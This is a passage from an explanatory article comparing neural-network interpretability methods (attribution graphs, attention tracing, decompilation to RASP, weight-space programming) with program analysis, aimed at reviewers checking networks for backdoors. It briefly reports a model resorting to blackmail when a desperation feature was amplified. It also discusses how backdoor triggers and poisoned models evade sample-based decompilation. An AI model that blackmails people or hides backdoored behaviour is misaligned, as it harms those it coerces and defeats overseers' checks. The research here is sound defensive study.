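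The adjusted weights can help distinguish features that seem to represent the same thing. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to represent the colour green. Suppressing one changes a model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged. In the adjusted weights, the second feature leads mostly to features for colour codes in web design. As expected, suppressing it changes the model's answer when the question asks for green's colour code.

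The researchers then gave a language model ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank which feature in each group would change a given answer. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. With only examples of text that activates the features, the score was 0.457. Adding the features' downstream connections lowered it to 0.381, and adding the tokens they promote lowered it to 0.355, a modest gain in a small test. In a separate case, several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one connected to features for acting on it. When the researchers amplified these features, that one was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail in a simulated scenario.

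### Attention and dynamic dispatch

So far, the virtual weights between features describe only direct effects at a single position in the text. Attention heads carry the effects between positions, in shares A_ij that vary with the text. For each pair of positions, a head calculates a score

score_ij = x_iᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · x_j

where x_i is the residual stream at the receiving position and x_j the residual stream at the position that might supply information. The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into the shares, which add up to 1.

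Dynamic dispatch causes a similar problem in code, but for a call such as `channel.send(y)`, a static tool can at least list every class with a `send` method and analyse them all. An attention head at the thousandth token of a text can draw on any of a thousand positions, and it usually takes a weighted mixture of several.

Attention can still be read statically in the simplest transformers. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one layer of attention and no MLP, where x_i and x_j are just token embeddings. They multiplied out the matrices to get two tables for each head. One shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, and the other shows how an attended token changes the predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the largest entries were often easy to understand.

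The tables also exposed mistakes. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head stores where to attend separately from what to predict, so it can't represent which endings belong with which prepositions. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by inspecting the weights, much as a static analyser finds errors in code.

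A second layer makes this much harder, because x_i and x_j then include whatever the first layer's heads moved into them. The number of routes between two features also grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. If ten layers have 12 heads each, and information can pass through one head or skip the layer, there are 13^10 routes, or about 138 billion. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. The paper's method looks for small groups of directions in which matching features at the two positions produce a high score.

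### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it is a form of dynamic analysis. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP layers. They do this once per model.
2. They run the model on the prompt and record the attention shares, the scaling factors that normalisation uses, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it.
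3. They hold all of these fixed. The transcoder's features then affect one another linearly, up to each feature's activation threshold.
4. They draw a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error from step 2 and the most likely output tokens.
5. They draw an edge from each node s to each later node t it affects, with strength a_s · w_st. Here w_st is the virtual weight plus any connection through the fixed attention heads.
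6. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

In the three-feature example, if only A is active, the graph has one edge, from A to A. The other eight connections disappear because each has an inactive feature on at least one end. If A and B are both active, the graph has four edges, including the two that weaken the readings, and in that case those two do affect the result.

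*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised association as well.

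The graph describes the transcoder version of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento". Dependence graphs for code rarely get a comparable check, but the language definition already guarantees what their edges mean.

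According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, several groups have since reimplemented attribution graphs for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

### How much of a computation the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are successes, so they don't show how well the method would work on a prompt that a safety reviewer has to understand.

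The transcoder is one source of error. Without the corrections from step 2, a version of an 18-layer test model built with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the most predictable ones. The corrections make the outputs match exactly, but the two models may still reach them in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a correlation of 0.72. The graphs predicted effects reasonably well one layer later but much less well after many layers.

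Every correction also appears in the graph as an error node, which affects other nodes but has no explanation of its own. For one example prompt, 61% of the input tokens' influence on the output passed through features alone, compared with 37% for a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer. Newer transcoders have brought only small gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a 0.04 improvement in this score (on a scale of 0 to 1) over a comparable transcoder that treats each layer separately.

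Error nodes are probably most common on unusual inputs, which may matter most to a safety reviewer. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request.

The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known names suppress other features that would make the model decline to answer. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher has to know why those other features stayed inactive, but the graph omits them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

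Holding attention fixed leaves the largest gap, because the graph then shows what a head moved but not why it attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how the model found that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and omits the step that identified 1945 as correct.

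### Extending the graphs to attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They used the fact that an attention score is a product of two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, plus terms for whatever the features don't capture:

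score_ij ≈ Σ_k Σ_l a_k · a_l · (d_kᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · d_l)

Feature k is active at the receiving position and feature l at the supplying one. The expression in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is a virtual weight for a pair of features instead of a single connection. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge. To keep the number of routes manageable, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, but this meant that effects through the MLP layers were no longer linear.

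For the sentence about Aunt Sally, some of the important pairs matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers suppressed those features on "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice.

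The method also gave a surprising account of how the model judges whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The model does not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow". The same heads help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the two kinds of head can be told apart from the weights without any features, because the eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ · W_K tend to be positive for the first kind and negative for the second. Those eigenvalues can be calculated without running the model, but it took a dynamic analysis to identify which heads to examine.

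The method still leaves much unexplained. The shares A_ij depend on competition between positions, so a full explanation of why a head attended to one word must also cover why it did not attend to the others. The method has no automatic way to find the important inhibiting effects. Kamath and colleagues also could not trace how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the earlier steps. The influence between features can also be spread over many heads. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty heads in ordinary GPT-2 were needed to account for 80% of it.

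### How reverse engineers combine the two

People who reverse engineer software also mix static and dynamic analysis. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* summarises a conversation between Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering. Yona explained that turning a whole program back into source code, which Nanda had imagined was the goal, is extremely hard and rarely the aim. Reverse engineers usually run the program on many inputs, form a guess about how it works, and then read only the code that matters for their question.

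Yona's example is a program that rejects an invalid serial number with a pop-up message. A reverse engineer can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every place that creates a pop-up, and then enter a wrong number. The breakpoint that triggers points to the relevant check and the chain of function calls that led there. It makes sense to read the instructions closely only after locating the check this way.

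Researchers studying attention heads and the "green" features worked in a similar order. They ran the model to find the relevant parts, then examined the weights to learn what those parts do. The failure to read a whole network statically is less damning because experts do not read whole binaries either.

Nanda's notes also describe an important difference between programs and networks. Programs usually represent their inputs in standard ways, and certain patterns are good clues to a function's purpose. For example, floating-point multiplication in code that handles images is probably decompressing them. Finding out how a network represents anything takes a lot of work.

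Yona's approach also needs a symptom to start from, such as the pop-up that a reverse engineer knows a wrong serial number will produce. A reviewer looking for an unknown backdoor does not know which input to try. Skipping the parts that seem irrelevant is fine for someone who can stop after finding one vulnerability, but not for a reviewer who wants to show that a network has no backdoor.

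## Recovering a program from trained weights

The fourth premise is that the relations between units together account for the network's behaviour. Attribution graphs test this for one prompt at a time. A stricter test is decompilation, which turns the weights into a human-readable program that behaves like the network on every input. Researchers have come close to this for small transformers trained on simple tasks, and for small networks whose weights a language model wrote.

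### The input's tree and the network's own

Language models do contain syntax trees in one sense, but these are trees of the text they process. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the grammar of English sentences in the activations of two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They used a probe, a simple model that learns to predict some property of the input from another network's activations. Theirs learns a matrix B for which

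‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's tree

where h_i is the activation vector for word i. Linking the words that end up closest together then gives roughly the tree a linguist would draw, as Hewitt's illustrated explanation, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, shows. Such a matrix existed for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines.

Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, did something similar for models of code. Their probe predicts three lists of values from which a program can rebuild the whole abstract syntax tree. One list gives, for each pair of neighbouring tokens, the height of the smallest subtree that contains both, after a conversion that leaves every node with at most two children. The two possible readings of `6 / 3 - 1` have different lists:

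| Reading | `6` and `/` | `/` and `3` | `3` and `-` | `-` and `1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6 / 3) - 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 / (3 - 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To rebuild the tree, the program splits the tokens at the largest number and then does the same with each part. The other two lists supply the node types.

On Python code, the trees recovered from the best model had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.37 for a model whose layers had random weights. A model trained only on ordinary English text still reached 0.68. The syntax was easiest to recover from the middle layers, and 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions were enough.

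A reviewer who gave the C function `foo` to such a model could therefore recover an approximate tree of `foo`, though a parser would give the exact one. The tree would not show how the model then predicts the next token, since two models with quite different algorithms, one of them with a backdoor, could both contain it. The probe also has to learn from correct trees. A parser supplied them in this case, but no parser can supply the correct tree of a network's own computation. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) adds that a property may be predictable from the activations without affecting the model's output.

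### RASP and Tracr

Writing down a network's own computation requires a language that suits transformers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced one, RASP, in 2021. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that every RASP program starts with two variables, the input's tokens and their positions. The program then builds new variables with a few kinds of operation. `select` marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and `aggregate` gathers values from the marked positions, so together they correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does.

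In slightly simplified notation, this program finds the token before each position:

```
previous = select(key position == query position - 1)
result   = aggregate(previous, tokens)
```

Given the letters c, a, t, it returns c at the second position and a at the third.

Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts element-wise operations into MLP weights, assigns each part of the program to a layer and stores different variables in perpendicular directions. The variables are therefore not in superposition, and anyone who compiled the network knows its source code. The LessWrong post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* describes using Tracr to train a decompiler. Tracr compiles random RASP programs, and a model learns from the pairs of programs and weights to translate weights back into programs.

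Such a decompiler can rely on regular patterns in the weights the compiler produces, which ordinarily trained weights lack. Tracr shows that transformers can run RASP programs, but it leaves open whether a transformer that learned a task from examples runs any similar program.

### An exact translation

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, using small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture and ordinary training. Other researchers change the architecture to make the translation easier, as in the Discrete Transformer. Huang and colleagues translate each network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` turns the scores into proportions with softmax, as real attention does.

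A D-RASP program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`. In the first layer, a head's attention score has four parts, because the token and the position at one end can each interact with the token and the position at the other. For two tokens, the matrix of scores is

A = Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · E

where E contains the token embeddings. The matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so it is one of the tables that Elhage and colleagues calculated for one-layer models.

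In later layers, the residual stream mixes contributions from many heads, and reading it directly would lose the connection to tokens and positions. Huang and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate variable for every path that information can take through the heads. One variable might contain the tokens that the second head of layer 1 collected, and another what a head in layer 2 collected from that one. Each variable still has one entry per token or per position, and the matrices along the path supply the weights. The program does not explain what the MLPs compute, however, and calls each original MLP as a function.

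Layer normalisation, the rescaling step that Turner and colleagues left out of their tiny model, gets in the way of this. It divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which depends on everything in the stream, so the effects of separate paths no longer add up. Huang and colleagues replace the varying factor with a constant γ′:

(x − average of x) · γ′ + β

They prove that if this replacement is acceptable, there is a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the transformer, and that its text can be derived from the parameters. The translation itself is therefore static. But checking whether the replacement is acceptable requires running the network, and the constants come from further training on sample inputs.

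The program is also far too long to read. Each head makes a new copy of every variable, and each head needs a `select` for every pair of variables. For a network with four layers and four heads per layer, Huang and colleagues' formula gives:

| Layer | Variables available to its heads | Pairs to compare, over four heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 |

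With the remaining operations included, the program has 16,201,616 lines. The program for a one-layer network with four heads has only 56. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, the same formula gives about 6 × 10^32 lines.

### From 16 million lines to three

Getting from this translation to something readable takes four steps, and all of them use sample inputs.

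1. Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every connection between components, such as the connection from one head to another. A closed gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. They train the gates to keep the output close to the original while leaving as few open as possible.
2. They write out the surviving connections as separate paths and prune those. They also try to split each MLP into several functions with one input each.
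3. They prune the pairs of variables that contribute to attention scores.
4. They try to replace each remaining matrix or function with one from a library of simple operations, such as "the key equals the query" or "keep only the largest entry".

A single gate in the first step can remove a huge number of paths at once, so nobody has to write out the 16 million lines. The training objective for the gates is

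divergence from the original output + λ · expected number of connections

A larger λ gives a shorter but less faithful program. Huang and colleagues try many values and measure each program's match accuracy, the share of random inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counts. They choose the shortest program that matches on at least 90% of inputs, and treat the decompilation as a failure if none does.

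For a network trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the result amounts to three lines:

```
1. shares     = average of token over all positions so far
2. scores     = shares × a large constant, for ordinary characters only
3. prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the letters o, b, r, o and a separator. At the separator, line 1 gives these shares:

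| Token | Share | Counts in line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| o | 2/6 | Yes |
| b | 1/6 | Yes |
| r | 1/6 | Yes |
| Start marker | 1/6 | No |
| Separator | 1/6 | No |

The letter o has the highest score, so the program predicts it. The one-layer and four-layer networks both reduced to this program, although their exact translations differed by more than 16 million lines.

Safety reviewers would want this kind of description. Without testing any strings, a reader can tell from its three lines that the order of the letters makes no difference and that equally common letters get equal scores.

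Other programs are nearly as clear. One network learned to copy strings in which no character repeats. Its program records the preceding character for every position. To continue the copy, it finds the position whose preceding character is the one it has just written, and copies the character there. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models, and Huang and colleagues' method recovered it automatically.

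A network for nested brackets, with a maximum depth of four, has to know how many brackets are open. Averaging gives it only shares, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as the unit. The program allows another opening bracket only while

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of the start marker

and allows the string to end only when the shares of opening and closing brackets are equal.

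The library supplied replacements for only 34% of the networks' `select` operations, 30% of the operations that produce output scores and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps of the matrices or examples of inputs and outputs. In a program for sorting numbers, for example, a heat map shows that attention gives more weight to the smallest number above the current one. These heat maps are readable because their rows and columns stand for tokens or positions.

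### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to decompile only the networks that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier theory had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program. The tasks included 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting, and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule).

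| Tasks | Network generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Network did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method failed on five of the languages that generalised, all with networks that scored 100% at every length. These networks seem to depend on the varying factor in layer normalisation, so the exact translation did not apply to them. One of the five languages was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for maximum depths of two, four and twelve. A short program may well exist for this network too, in a form the method cannot find.

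The link with generalisation also has exceptions in which a network fails to generalise but can still be decompiled. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on a task that interleaves three majority votes, and two could be decompiled even though none met their standard for generalisation.

Six other networks are more worrying for a reviewer. They were almost perfect on inputs of the lengths they had trained on but mostly useless on longer ones, and decompilation failed for all six. It may have failed because no simple program would reproduce their erratic outputs on long inputs, so Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage on short inputs only. This made it possible to decompile only three of the six. Evidently, the best available method can fail to decompile a network even when the network does a simple task almost perfectly on every kind of input it was trained for.

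Huang and colleagues regard these failures as a finding about transformers, since no short program can be extracted from a network that never learned one. That is a reasonable scientific interpretation, but a reviewer has to assess whatever network a developer submits. The reviewer could at least treat a failed decompilation as a warning and examine the network more closely, as they would a program that an analyser cannot parse.

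The successes are encouraging evidence that networks that learned the same thing can yield the same units, which was a problem for sparse autoencoders. All ten networks trained from different random seeds to find the most frequent character gave the same program, although their pruned graphs took seven different forms. The same operation can be in a different head or layer in each network, but the program doesn't record its location. A rule written about the program could therefore apply to all ten networks. The agreement was weaker on harder tasks. Of ten networks that copied strings without repeated pairs of characters, seven could be decompiled, and they gave four different programs.

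### What a 90% match can miss

The exact translation preserves everything the linearised network does, including any backdoor. But the later steps favour short programs and compare outputs on random inputs, so they tend to discard mechanisms that those inputs rarely activate.

The two small checkpoints that differed only in one weight, w, show how this could happen. The harmless one agrees with the backdoored one on 15 of 16 inputs, or 93.75%. If all inputs are equally likely, the harmless network's formula, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), would meet the 90% criterion and count as a faithful account of the backdoored network. It would also be chosen over the backdoored network's own formula because it is shorter.

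A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, since a trigger of several words may occur in fewer than one in a billion random texts. Huang and colleagues wanted to learn whether transformers run simple algorithms, and a 90% threshold is reasonable for that. For safety, the program must also match the transformer on rare inputs, and random sampling cannot establish that it does.

### Axioms from program analysis

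Palumbo and colleagues asked what evidence an analyst should give before claiming that a program describes a network. They based their answer on abstract interpretation, a static analysis method that replaces actual values with simpler descriptions. For instance, an analyser that keeps only the signs of numbers can conclude that the product of two negative numbers is positive. A function α turns values into descriptions, and another function γ turns descriptions back into values.

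For a network, α turns the activations after each layer into symbols that a person can understand, and γ turns the symbols back into activations. The analyst writes a program with one step for each part of the network. Four axioms then set out what has to hold for every step i, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's first i steps give the same symbols as applying α to the network's activations at that point |
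| Component equivalence | Step i alone gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own activations, translated by α |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's output stays the same when the first i steps of the program replace the first i parts of the network |
| Component replaceability | The output stays the same when step i replaces only the matching part |

The prefix axioms guard against errors that build up across steps. If each of three steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program may be wrong on as many as 15%. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues, in their well-known analysis of a modular addition network, gave evidence like that required by the component axioms but did not check the prefixes. The 90% criterion for D-RASP compares only final outputs, although the pruned D-RASP programs do consist of parts of the original network.

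These axioms are weaker than the sound abstract interpretation they are modeled on, which covers every possible run of a program. Each axiom concerns inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, and researchers estimate ε by counting failures in a test set. The four axioms also do not limit how complicated α may be, so they allow the problem Sutter and colleagues found, in which α does the calculation that the analyst attributes to the network.

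Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses with two terms each, such as

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)

and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Here, making x₀ true and the other two variables false works. The network handled formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

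The network's first layer acts as a parser. At the second term of each clause, the attention head attends mainly to that term and the one before it, and the layer stores the combined clause there. The heads in the second layer then attend mostly to these positions. Attention patterns were not enough to explain what happens next, so the researchers fitted decision trees, which are nested sets of yes-or-no questions. They concluded that the network evaluates the formula under different assignments of values to its five variables (only 32 are possible).

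This network therefore recovers the structure of its input and uses it, but parsing is only half of its program. A probe for clauses could have found the parsing but not the enumeration of assignments that follows. Each further variable doubles the number of assignments, a limitation that accuracy figures would not reveal. The same approach would soon become impractical as variables are added, whereas standard algorithms for 2-SAT remain fast.

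### Weights that a language model wrote

The cleanest decompilation so far comes from networks whose weights were written directly by a language model rather than learned through training. Researchers at MIT reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of small game-playing networks in a single reply. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a note from the Alan Turing Institute that followed within days, reproduced the result and then tried to do the reverse, recovering a program from the weights.

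The test used a network that plays a miniature version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and break bricks. Two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, separately received the network's weights and architecture, along with the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network, any of its layers or the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes. When the researchers ran the programs, both matched the network's move in all 49,189 game states tested.

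The two models also agreed on how the network works. Two of its units track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where the ball will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, so the network ignores them. This matched the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. Even without information about the game, both models wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs on every possible board, and worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid.

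In this case, static analysis went all the way from weights to a program, with no sample inputs and no 90% threshold. But the network was a compiled program to begin with, and its weights look nothing like trained ones:

| | Written by Astra | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are not zero | 4% | Nearly all |
| Median size of the weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

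Only 815 of the written network's 20,486 weights are non-zero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. The weights into the second layer are so large that its units are always either fully on or fully off. Each of these units behaves as an `if` statement, so a decompiler can translate it directly. Although the result is good evidence that language models can read such code, it is weak evidence about trained networks.

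A related experiment suggests how different trained networks are. The Turing researchers trained networks on games of their own design, with the same grid of inputs, and asked Astra to describe each game from the weights without tools. Astra reliably found the layout. For a game of Whac-A-Mole, it identified the nine holes and realised that some held something dangerous. It missed that the player hits a mole by choosing to stand still, and thought stepping on the mole was enough.

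The board's layout is easy to find because the first layer has a weight for every square, and people can also see the layout in a simple heat map. The rules of the game depend on how the later layers combine those inputs. In similar tests with language models, Astra could sometimes identify the poisoned model but never found the trigger.

### Tasks without a short program

Breakout suits a program because a few rules are enough to play it well. To test a task where a few rules are not enough, the Turing researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without any images to learn from.

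| Classifier | Based on training images | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Networks written by Astra, average of three | No | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | Yes | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same architecture | Yes | 96.7% |

Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and bars, and a second layer to compare them with hand-drawn versions of each digit. Its networks recognised 74–86% of the 0s and 1s, but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra did equally well when asked for a network that reads digits turned on their side, so the networks were not copies of one it had memorised.

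The experiment tested writing a program, not recovering one from trained weights, and both of the better classifiers had an advantage because they used the images. It therefore does not show that digit recognition has no short program, or that a trained digit network can't be decompiled. The template classifier is itself a very short program that averages the images of each digit, then picks the closest average. Astra lacked the 7,840 numbers that make up the ten averages.

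This distinction probably matters for larger networks as well. Take the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A readable program for it needs only one line:

```
answer = capital_of(state_of(city))
```

But `state_of` needs an entry for every city, because no program can give the right answers without that information. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They think a model may still contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they have not tested this. Decompiling a language model might then produce some readable procedures and very large tables.

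In ordinary software, a reviewer can check code that uses a database with millions of rows, because the columns have names and each row is separate from the others. But a network stores its facts in overlapping directions, and a reviewer who tries to separate them again faces the problem of choosing units.

Some questions also depend on information that the weights do not contain. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems about building, repairing and analysing small networks. It could use Python and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train one. They grouped the problems by what determines the right answer:

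| What determines the answer | Solved |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and a statistical model given in the task | 256 of 271 |
| The network's behaviour on real data that Astra could not see | 514 of 742 |

Astra solved problems from the weights alone, such as finding the highest output that a six-layer network can produce and an input that produces it. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, and most of those also depended on unseen data such as photographs. A network's weights determine its answer for any photograph, but not which photographs people will take. CodeQL has a similar difficulty when it lacks information about who can edit a configuration file.

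Some of the failures reflect the skill of the model doing the analysis rather than the complexity of the task. In five groups of related problems, Astra missed programs of 2 to 30 lines that could solve most cases, for example by treating a non-linear network as linear. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

A backdoor may be readable even if the rest of a language model is not, because it can be a very short program: if the trigger is present, do something harmful. However, Huang and colleagues' method would extract it only if the sample inputs included the trigger.

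## Training networks that are easier to take apart

The networks discussed so far were hard to read partly because they weren't trained to be readable. Language designers make sure a parser can handle their languages, but ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions. If training also rewarded readability, a network's units and connections might be much more like those of code.

Some researchers restrict the network so strictly that it is effectively a program written in another notation. Others keep the usual architecture but remove most of the connections.

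### Transformers that convert to Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) takes the strict approach of modifying the transformer so that its residual stream holds a fixed set of named variables, each in its own dimensions. Every attention head reads particular variables and writes its result as a new one, so the variables never overlap the way features do in superposition. Each head uses a table to determine which value to look for and copies from the nearest position that has it, and each MLP is a lookup table.

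These choices are all-or-nothing, but training works by small adjustments, so Friedman and colleagues train probabilities over the choices and keep the most probable ones at the end. A fixed procedure then converts the network into a Python program with identical outputs. This program has an actual syntax tree, and the researchers traced its errors with a standard Python debugger.

On inputs of at most 16 tokens, the programs were over 99% accurate on five of seven algorithmic tasks, including sorting. They were also slightly better than a standard transformer at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they fell behind the standard transformer, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, because a person can write a perfect program in the same format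 for many of these tasks.

A program that is easy to parse can still be hard to understand. One sorting program was about 300 lines long, and much of it consisted of rules of thumb. For example, one attention head attends to a 1 when filling the early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones.

### MIPS and the Discrete Transformer

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, used a different kind of network and fewer restrictions. Their method, MIPS, starts with a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. MIPS searches for the smallest such network that does a task perfectly, then looks for whole numbers or bits in its hidden states. If a hidden state only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, MIPS rewrites them as

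1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2

and treats the state as the integer in braces. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to an output bit and a carry bit. The network's behaviour then fits in a table of integers, and symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given data, turns the table into Python. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which the recurrent networks had learned perfectly.

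*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Discrete Transformer, which brings this approach to transformers. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Attention heads only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP normally takes two numbers and returns one.

The network chooses its inputs by sampling, and a temperature τ controls how decisive the choice is. Suppose two candidate inputs have scores of 1 and 0. In a simplified version that uses only softmax(score / τ), the shares are:

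| Temperature | Share of the first input | Share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

Training starts at 10, which lets the network try out many connections, and gradually lowers the temperature to 0.1, by which point each choice is practically fixed. Zhang and colleagues then extract a program in three steps:

1. They test two hypotheses about each attention head on sample inputs. Either it copies from a fixed number of positions back, or it picks the largest or smallest value among recent positions.
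2. They record the inputs and outputs of each MLP and use symbolic regression to find a formula.
3. They work backward from the output, substituting these definitions and dropping variables with very small output weights.

For a network that reports whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code simplifies to

y = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 · x_t · x_{t−1}

which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Unlike Friedman and colleagues' conversion, this procedure doesn't guarantee that the program matches the network on every input, because it relies on sample runs.

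Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with the published MIPS results on 24 tasks with integer outputs:

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, including parity, maximum and addition modulo 3 | Solved | 100% |
| Binary addition | Solved | 99% |
| Balanced parentheses | Not solved | 98% |
| Division by 3 | Not solved | 67% |
| `magnetic`, a physics task | Not solved | 2% |

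MIPS thus solved one more of these tasks perfectly. The Discrete Transformer has the advantage of handling continuous quantities, and it produced accurate programs for five tasks that involve them, such as computing a moving average. The choice of tasks favours both methods, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes.

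The architecture also influences which of several equivalent programs the network learns. A network trained to find the larger of two numbers normally does so in an MLP. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the network learned to copy the larger number with an attention head instead. This helps somewhat with the problem of non-unique explanations, because a designer can rule out some of the alternatives beforehand. But the networks in the main comparison had one or two layers and processed sequences of ten numbers, so they were far simpler than a language model.

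### Forcing most weights to zero

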